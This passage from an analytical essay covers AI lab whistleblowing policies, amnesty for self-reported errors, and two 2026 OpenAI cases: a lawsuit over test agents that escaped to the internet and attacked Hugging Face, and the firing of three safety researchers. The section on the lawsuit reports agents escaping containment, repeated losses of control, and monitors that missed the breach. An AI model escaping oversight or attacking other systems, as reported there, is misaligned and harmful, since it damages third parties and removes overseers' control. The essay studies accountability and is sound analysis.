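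The problem extends to people who build AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study from October in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. That figure presumably includes people who held back once as well as people who always do. Promising not to fire them would not remove this fear, because the penalty is that their colleagues think less of them.

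The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interviewed current and former frontier lab staff for *AI Companies*, which reports that many of them did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One interviewee expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider at one company said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken the training on how to report. AIWI campaigns for better policies and does not say how many people it interviewed, so the accounts show that these fears exist but not how common they are.

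### The labs' own channels

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees and contractors report misconduct or safety concerns. They can report anonymously, by phone or in writing, through an "Integrity Line". OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify the sender, but it can ask follow-up questions through the line.

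OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. It requires managers to pass concerns on promptly, and it protects people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Safety concerns go through a different process. The compliance team reviews them with experts and may take them to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The review is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, and OpenAI does not consider it a formal investigation. The 30-day deadline appears only in the section on misconduct, so the engineer who left the connection open would know when to expect an answer about a colleague's fraud, but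 not about her own safety concern.

The policy also lists intentional breaches of OpenAI's own AI safety rules as misconduct, but not accidental ones like the engineer's. This distinction resembles just culture. However, OpenAI does not promise leniency to people who report their own mistakes. It forbids retaliation for raising a concern, and its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who gave the engineer a poor review for the slip could therefore argue that he was punishing the mistake and not the report.

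Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, while other policies cover other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its models and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

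The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine AI companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Companies got a zero wherever the institute had no information. Google and xAI have no public policy, so their scores rest mainly on what they told the institute. Meta's scores rest partly on what it told the institute.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
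|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting with replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching for retaliation for a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average, all criteria | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

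OpenAI's zero for anonymous reporting looks like a mistake, since its policy describes a line that lets the company and an anonymous reporter write to each other. The zeros in the last two criteria are more important, because without figures on how many people report, how many do so anonymously and what happens to them afterwards, neither employees nor outsiders can tell whether a well-written policy works.

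California's SB 53 requires large AI labs to give monthly updates on their investigation and response to employees who report through the anonymous channel. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive at any frontier lab but notes that it does not promise monthly updates. An engineer who hears nothing for three months may conclude that reporting was pointless, which makes her less likely to take the risk again.

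AIWI advises insiders to consult a lawyer before making a serious internal report, and its figures suggest that reporting internally carries a higher risk of retaliation. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first reported internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If the two figures described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a higher risk for internal reporters is not surprising, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about.

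### Whether amnesty shelters careless staff

Critics of lenient reporting rules argue that people take less care if they can escape a penalty by confessing. The engineer's numbers partly support them. If she would otherwise hide her mistakes, each one costs her $15,000 on average. A full amnesty reduces that to zero, so she has less reason to run through her checklist.

A partial amnesty largely avoids the problem. If the lab charged her $14,000 for a mistake she reported, she would report it, because hiding it would cost her $15,000. She would also have almost as much reason to be careful as before. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that, in general, an authority can offer people who report themselves a lower penalty without weakening deterrence, as long as the penalty roughly matches what they would expect to lose by hiding.

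The lab would have to set the penalty for reported mistakes lower still, because employees disagree about how likely discovery is. An engineer who thinks the chance is 5% will hide a mistake if reporting it costs more than $7,500. A penalty also does little to prevent an honest error, since she did not choose to forget the connection. This is a reason to penalize bad habits but not honest errors.

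Some experimental evidence supports the critics. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of reporting systems in which the punishment for misconduct is mild and hesitant, as it usually is in companies. Such a system may make a company look honest while misconduct remains common. The experiment concerns deliberate wrongdoing, which no sensible amnesty would cover. But a lab that never acts on reports will eventually stop getting them, because colleagues will see no point in reporting anyone.

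The usual reply to the critics is that an amnesty can exclude the people they worry about, as the FAA's does. A lab could promise not to dismiss anyone who reports a mistake within three days of noticing it, unless they knowingly took a serious risk, altered logs or hid an earlier mistake of the same kind. This would protect the engineer who forgot the connection but not a colleague who opened it on purpose to make his tests run faster.

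These exclusions give the colleague no reason to report himself, although his mistake is more dangerous than the engineer's, so the lab has to find it through logs or other people. They can also frighten employees they were not meant for. If reporting carries no other penalty but the engineer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the lab will call her slip reckless and dismiss her, she will hide it. The lab could reduce that fear by publishing past decisions without names and by having someone outside her chain of command judge her conduct before learning how much harm it did.

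A lab also cannot promise leniency on behalf of anyone else. The FAA's promise matters to pilots because the FAA is the agency that would suspend them. Vaught's hospital could not have stopped a prosecutor from charging her, even if it had kept her on. In March 2024, Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause at work, except for willful, malicious or intentional misconduct. No state has done the same for engineers, so if the agent had broken into another company's computers overnight, the lab could promise the engineer that she would keep her job but not that prosecutors wouldn't charge her.

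## Two OpenAI cases from 2026: a company sued and three researchers dismissed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. California later sued the company. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for how they had handled sensitive information. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the attack.

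### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100" as defendants. Plaintiffs in California use "Doe" as a placeholder for defendants they cannot yet name, so Bonta could add an executive or an engineer later.

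Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing while telling the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control. He says it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

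An allegation about culture suits a case against a company because Bonta doesn't have to prove which manager made which decision. Petrin similarly proposes that courts judge the enterprise as a whole. The allegation would be much less useful against an individual, because no single person creates a culture.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law against public nuisances. Bonta wants civil penalties, an injunction to control OpenAI's future conduct and an order to "abate", or remove, the danger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If there were one violation for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise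 about safety, it would be $2.5 billion. The injunction may matter more than a penalty of either size, because it could slow down testing.

OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Before the suit, it had conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosing such incidents (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). By late October it had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from members of Congress (described in Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). None of this is an admission of Bonta's main allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed its models without adequate safeguards, and no court has ruled on it.

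### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before Bonta sued, four groups had sued five developers under the same law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as plaintiffs, and companies belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups argue that these companies do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them or realistic plan to prevent further harm.

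The plaintiffs ask only for an injunction. Private parties can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they have to show that the conduct cost them money or property. That may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is about future catastrophes.

Much of the plaintiffs' case rests on statements by chief executives, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go very badly. Yet the plaintiffs are suing only the companies. If a law punished executives who knew of a risk and went ahead, these remarks would be evidence against the speakers, and a cautious lawyer would advise chief executives to stop making them. A law that instead tested whether executives took reasonable steps would avoid this problem.

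### Warnings before the breach

Neither lawsuit named a manager or engineer as a defendant when it was filed. It is unclear whether OpenAI disciplined anyone over the breach, because companies seldom announce such decisions.

Executives who reportedly received a warning may have the most to explain. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote to Altman. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin reports that the executives defended the pace of testing by pointing to release deadlines.

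If this is accurate, the failure was a management decision, like the early launch of the medical chatbot. An executive who continues after a specific warning is close to recklessness. But the public account comes from a newspaper and then a letter from critics, and it omits the executives' identities and how specific the warnings were. If a lab's staff raise 200 safety concerns a year and one of them foreshadows a disaster, ignoring that one looks much worse afterwards than it did at the time, unless the concern was serious and easy to fix.

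OpenAI has supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. In late October it announced that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detection is easier when a monitor's designers already know what happened, so the real warning might have come later or not at all. Even a few hours' warning might have been enough for someone to shut the agents down.

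The agents' logs would show what the agents did, but an investigator would need emails and approval records to work out who decided to keep testing. Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI for the logs on August 10, according to his office (2026). OpenAI's August 31 reply directed him to its public reports and independent assessments. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it left out the logs, and the October letter also criticizes it for not mentioning the two employees' warnings.

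The independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research could not fill this gap. The two organizations had six days inside OpenAI. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released an inquiry to OpenAI, citing reports that the company might have limited the audit.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI later told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations.

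The researchers published a letter on October 8. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

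OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked secret can spread it further and publicly accusing named people risks a libel suit. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, it could help someone break in, and OpenAI would be right to guard it.

The researchers' account is more detailed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The table lists the reasons each researcher says OpenAI gave them.

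| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the breach investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Balesni | Tests for misalignment; an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details, and understood that senior people supported the work |
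| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason in conversation, not in writing. The reason given for Balesni's dismissal comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI. They point out that OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with independent auditors, two days before the dismissals. When Fortune asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

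The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They say the article undermined their efforts to persuade companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. This does not settle much, because both someone leaking secrets and a careful person worried about losing a phone would want the messages to disappear. If the messages are gone, they can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

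Both accounts could be largely true. A company can have a clear written policy that every disclosure needs approval while its managers encourage staff to talk freely to an auditor who has six days to finish. In that case, the researchers could have broken the policy by working as everyone else did.

### Are they whistleblowers?

Employers in California can generally dismiss staff for any reason that is not illegal. The three researchers' legal position therefore depends more on whistleblower law than on whether OpenAI treated them fairly. Casar and his colleagues called them "apparent whistleblowers", though the researchers' own letter does not use the word.

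All three probably did the kind of safety work that SB 53 covers, but their legal difficulty is whom they spoke to. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly because he did not yet know what the researchers had shared.

Korbak and Balesni's account of why OpenAI dismissed them would hurt them in court, because the law does not protect talking to METR or other outside groups. They would have a much better case if an earlier report to a manager had contributed to the decision. Balesni discussed the loss of monitoring with board members and senior executives, and California's general statute protects internal reports even when making them is part of the employee's job. But that statute covers breaches of law, and making a model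 harder to monitor may not be one. Under SB 53, he would need reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk.

A court would want to know four things.

| Question | Answer that would favor OpenAI | Answer that would favor the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What reached outsiders? | Infrastructure details that OpenAI had never agreed to share | Findings that the auditors needed for their work |
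| What were the rules at the time? | A written rule forbade this conduct and staff knew it | Managers had approved the contact, or no rule covered it |
| Had any of the three reported a danger or a breach of law to a manager or an authority? | No | Yes, shortly before the dismissals |
| How did OpenAI treat others who did the same? | It dismissed them too | They kept their jobs |

The third question comes first because the researchers have no claim without a protected report, however harsh their dismissal. If they made such a report after early July, California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would apply, and OpenAI would have to rebut it. The fourth question affects whether OpenAI can prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

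The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not have changed the result, since it too protects reports to officials and supervisors. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators would stop a lab from punishing METR or Redwood, but not from punishing an employee who talks to them.

The lawmakers asked in their letter what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by November 13. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply. By early December there was no sign in the press of an answer, a lawsuit by the researchers or an official inquiry into the dismissals, though OpenAI may have replied privately. Bonta's first subpoena and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI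 and Anthropic became public around the time of the dismissals, but they concerned AI incidents and safety practices.

### Will colleagues keep quiet?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had already made former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang told staff on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

The expected-sanction formula shows how this could happen even if OpenAI's decision was justified. Suppose a safety engineer wants to tell an outside evaluator about a flaw in a test, and would give up $10,000 to see it fixed. Dismissal would cost her $500,000. If she thinks the conversation carries a 1% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $5,000 and she speaks. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 4%, her expected loss is $20,000 and she keeps quiet.

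A clear rule could bring her estimate back down even if the penalty stayed the same. If OpenAI published a list of what staff may tell evaluators, she could mention the flaw safely and would still know not to describe the company's servers. The researchers asked for such a rule in their letter. OpenAI would benefit too, because a rule that staff understand would deter real leaks better than one they have to guess at.

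Nobody outside OpenAI can yet measure the effect. The attorney general's yearly publication on employees' reports begins in 2027, so there will be no earlier figures to compare it with, and it will not include reports to METR. The former employees know the culture well, but they have a reason to describe their dismissals as a threat to everyone.

Two cases at one company cannot show how labs usually treat staff, and these two grew partly out of the same breach and investigation. Contested dismissals are also more likely to reach the press than quiet warnings or lost bonuses. It is therefore too early to conclude that OpenAI punishes people who talk and spares those who cause accidents. One case is still enough to show a gap in the law. A lab can invite an outside auditor, assign an employee to work with it, and later dismiss him over what he told the auditor, and California's whistleblower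 statutes may give him no claim.

### What other rules might have changed

A certificate signed before a product launch would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were running on experimental models. One that covered internal testing might have helped, because an officer would have had to state every quarter that he had told the board about each serious weakness he knew of in the company's monitoring. If the two employees' warnings had reached him, he would have had to pass them on or sign a false certificate. Sub-certification would have covered any executive who kept the warnings from him.

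Personal liability for named executives would have applied more directly. Under the *Park* rule, prosecutors would look for whoever had the authority to slow the tests and did not. Under the British test, a regulator would ask whether that person took reasonable steps, and a shipping deadline would be a weak excuse for ignoring a specific warning. Either rule would give Bonta's successors someone to pursue besides the company. Either might also have made the executives more cautious when they were warned, which would have been better than prosecuting them afterwards.

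A licence would probably have done little to prevent the breach. Under Sharma's plan, engineers testing a model that is not yet a product might not need a licence. Even if they did, OpenAI could have asked another engineer to run a test that the first refused.

Immunity for people who report their own mistakes would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the escaping agents and kept quiet out of fear. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed the signs, which doesn't settle whether anyone kept quiet out of fear. The two employees, however, spoke up months earlier. According to the lawmakers, executives heard them and went ahead, so a duty to answer safety warnings in writing would have been more useful than a promise not to punish anyone.

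For the dismissals, a certificate requiring executives to tell the outside evaluator about serious weaknesses would have made some of the contact with METR a duty of the company. Korbak could have cited that duty when OpenAI questioned him. The certificate would not have protected anyone who passed on unrelated secrets.

A regulator with power over named executives could have examined evidence that OpenAI has kept private. An executive who approved checks on researchers' phones would have to justify them to someone outside the company, as Jes Staley of Barclays had to justify trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter. The executive might have a good justification, since a company is entitled to investigate a leak.

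If the researchers had been licensed, OpenAI could have complained to their licensing board, which would have heard both sides before deciding whether they had broken a professional duty. A hearing would not have restored their jobs, but being cleared would have helped them find new ones, and other engineers would have learned from a finding against them what conduct was prohibited.

Immunity would have mattered most to Wang. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If so, a rule like the FAA's would have protected her from punishment, because she made an honest error and reported it promptly. OpenAI alleges several violations by the three and has not said which were hers, so it may have dismissed her for more than the email. If the email was the only reason, OpenAI punished a mistake she reported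 herself, which gives her colleagues a reason to hide theirs. Korbak and Balesni do not think they made a mistake, so immunity for reporting one would not have helped them. They needed a written rule, before the investigation began, on what they could tell METR and Redwood.
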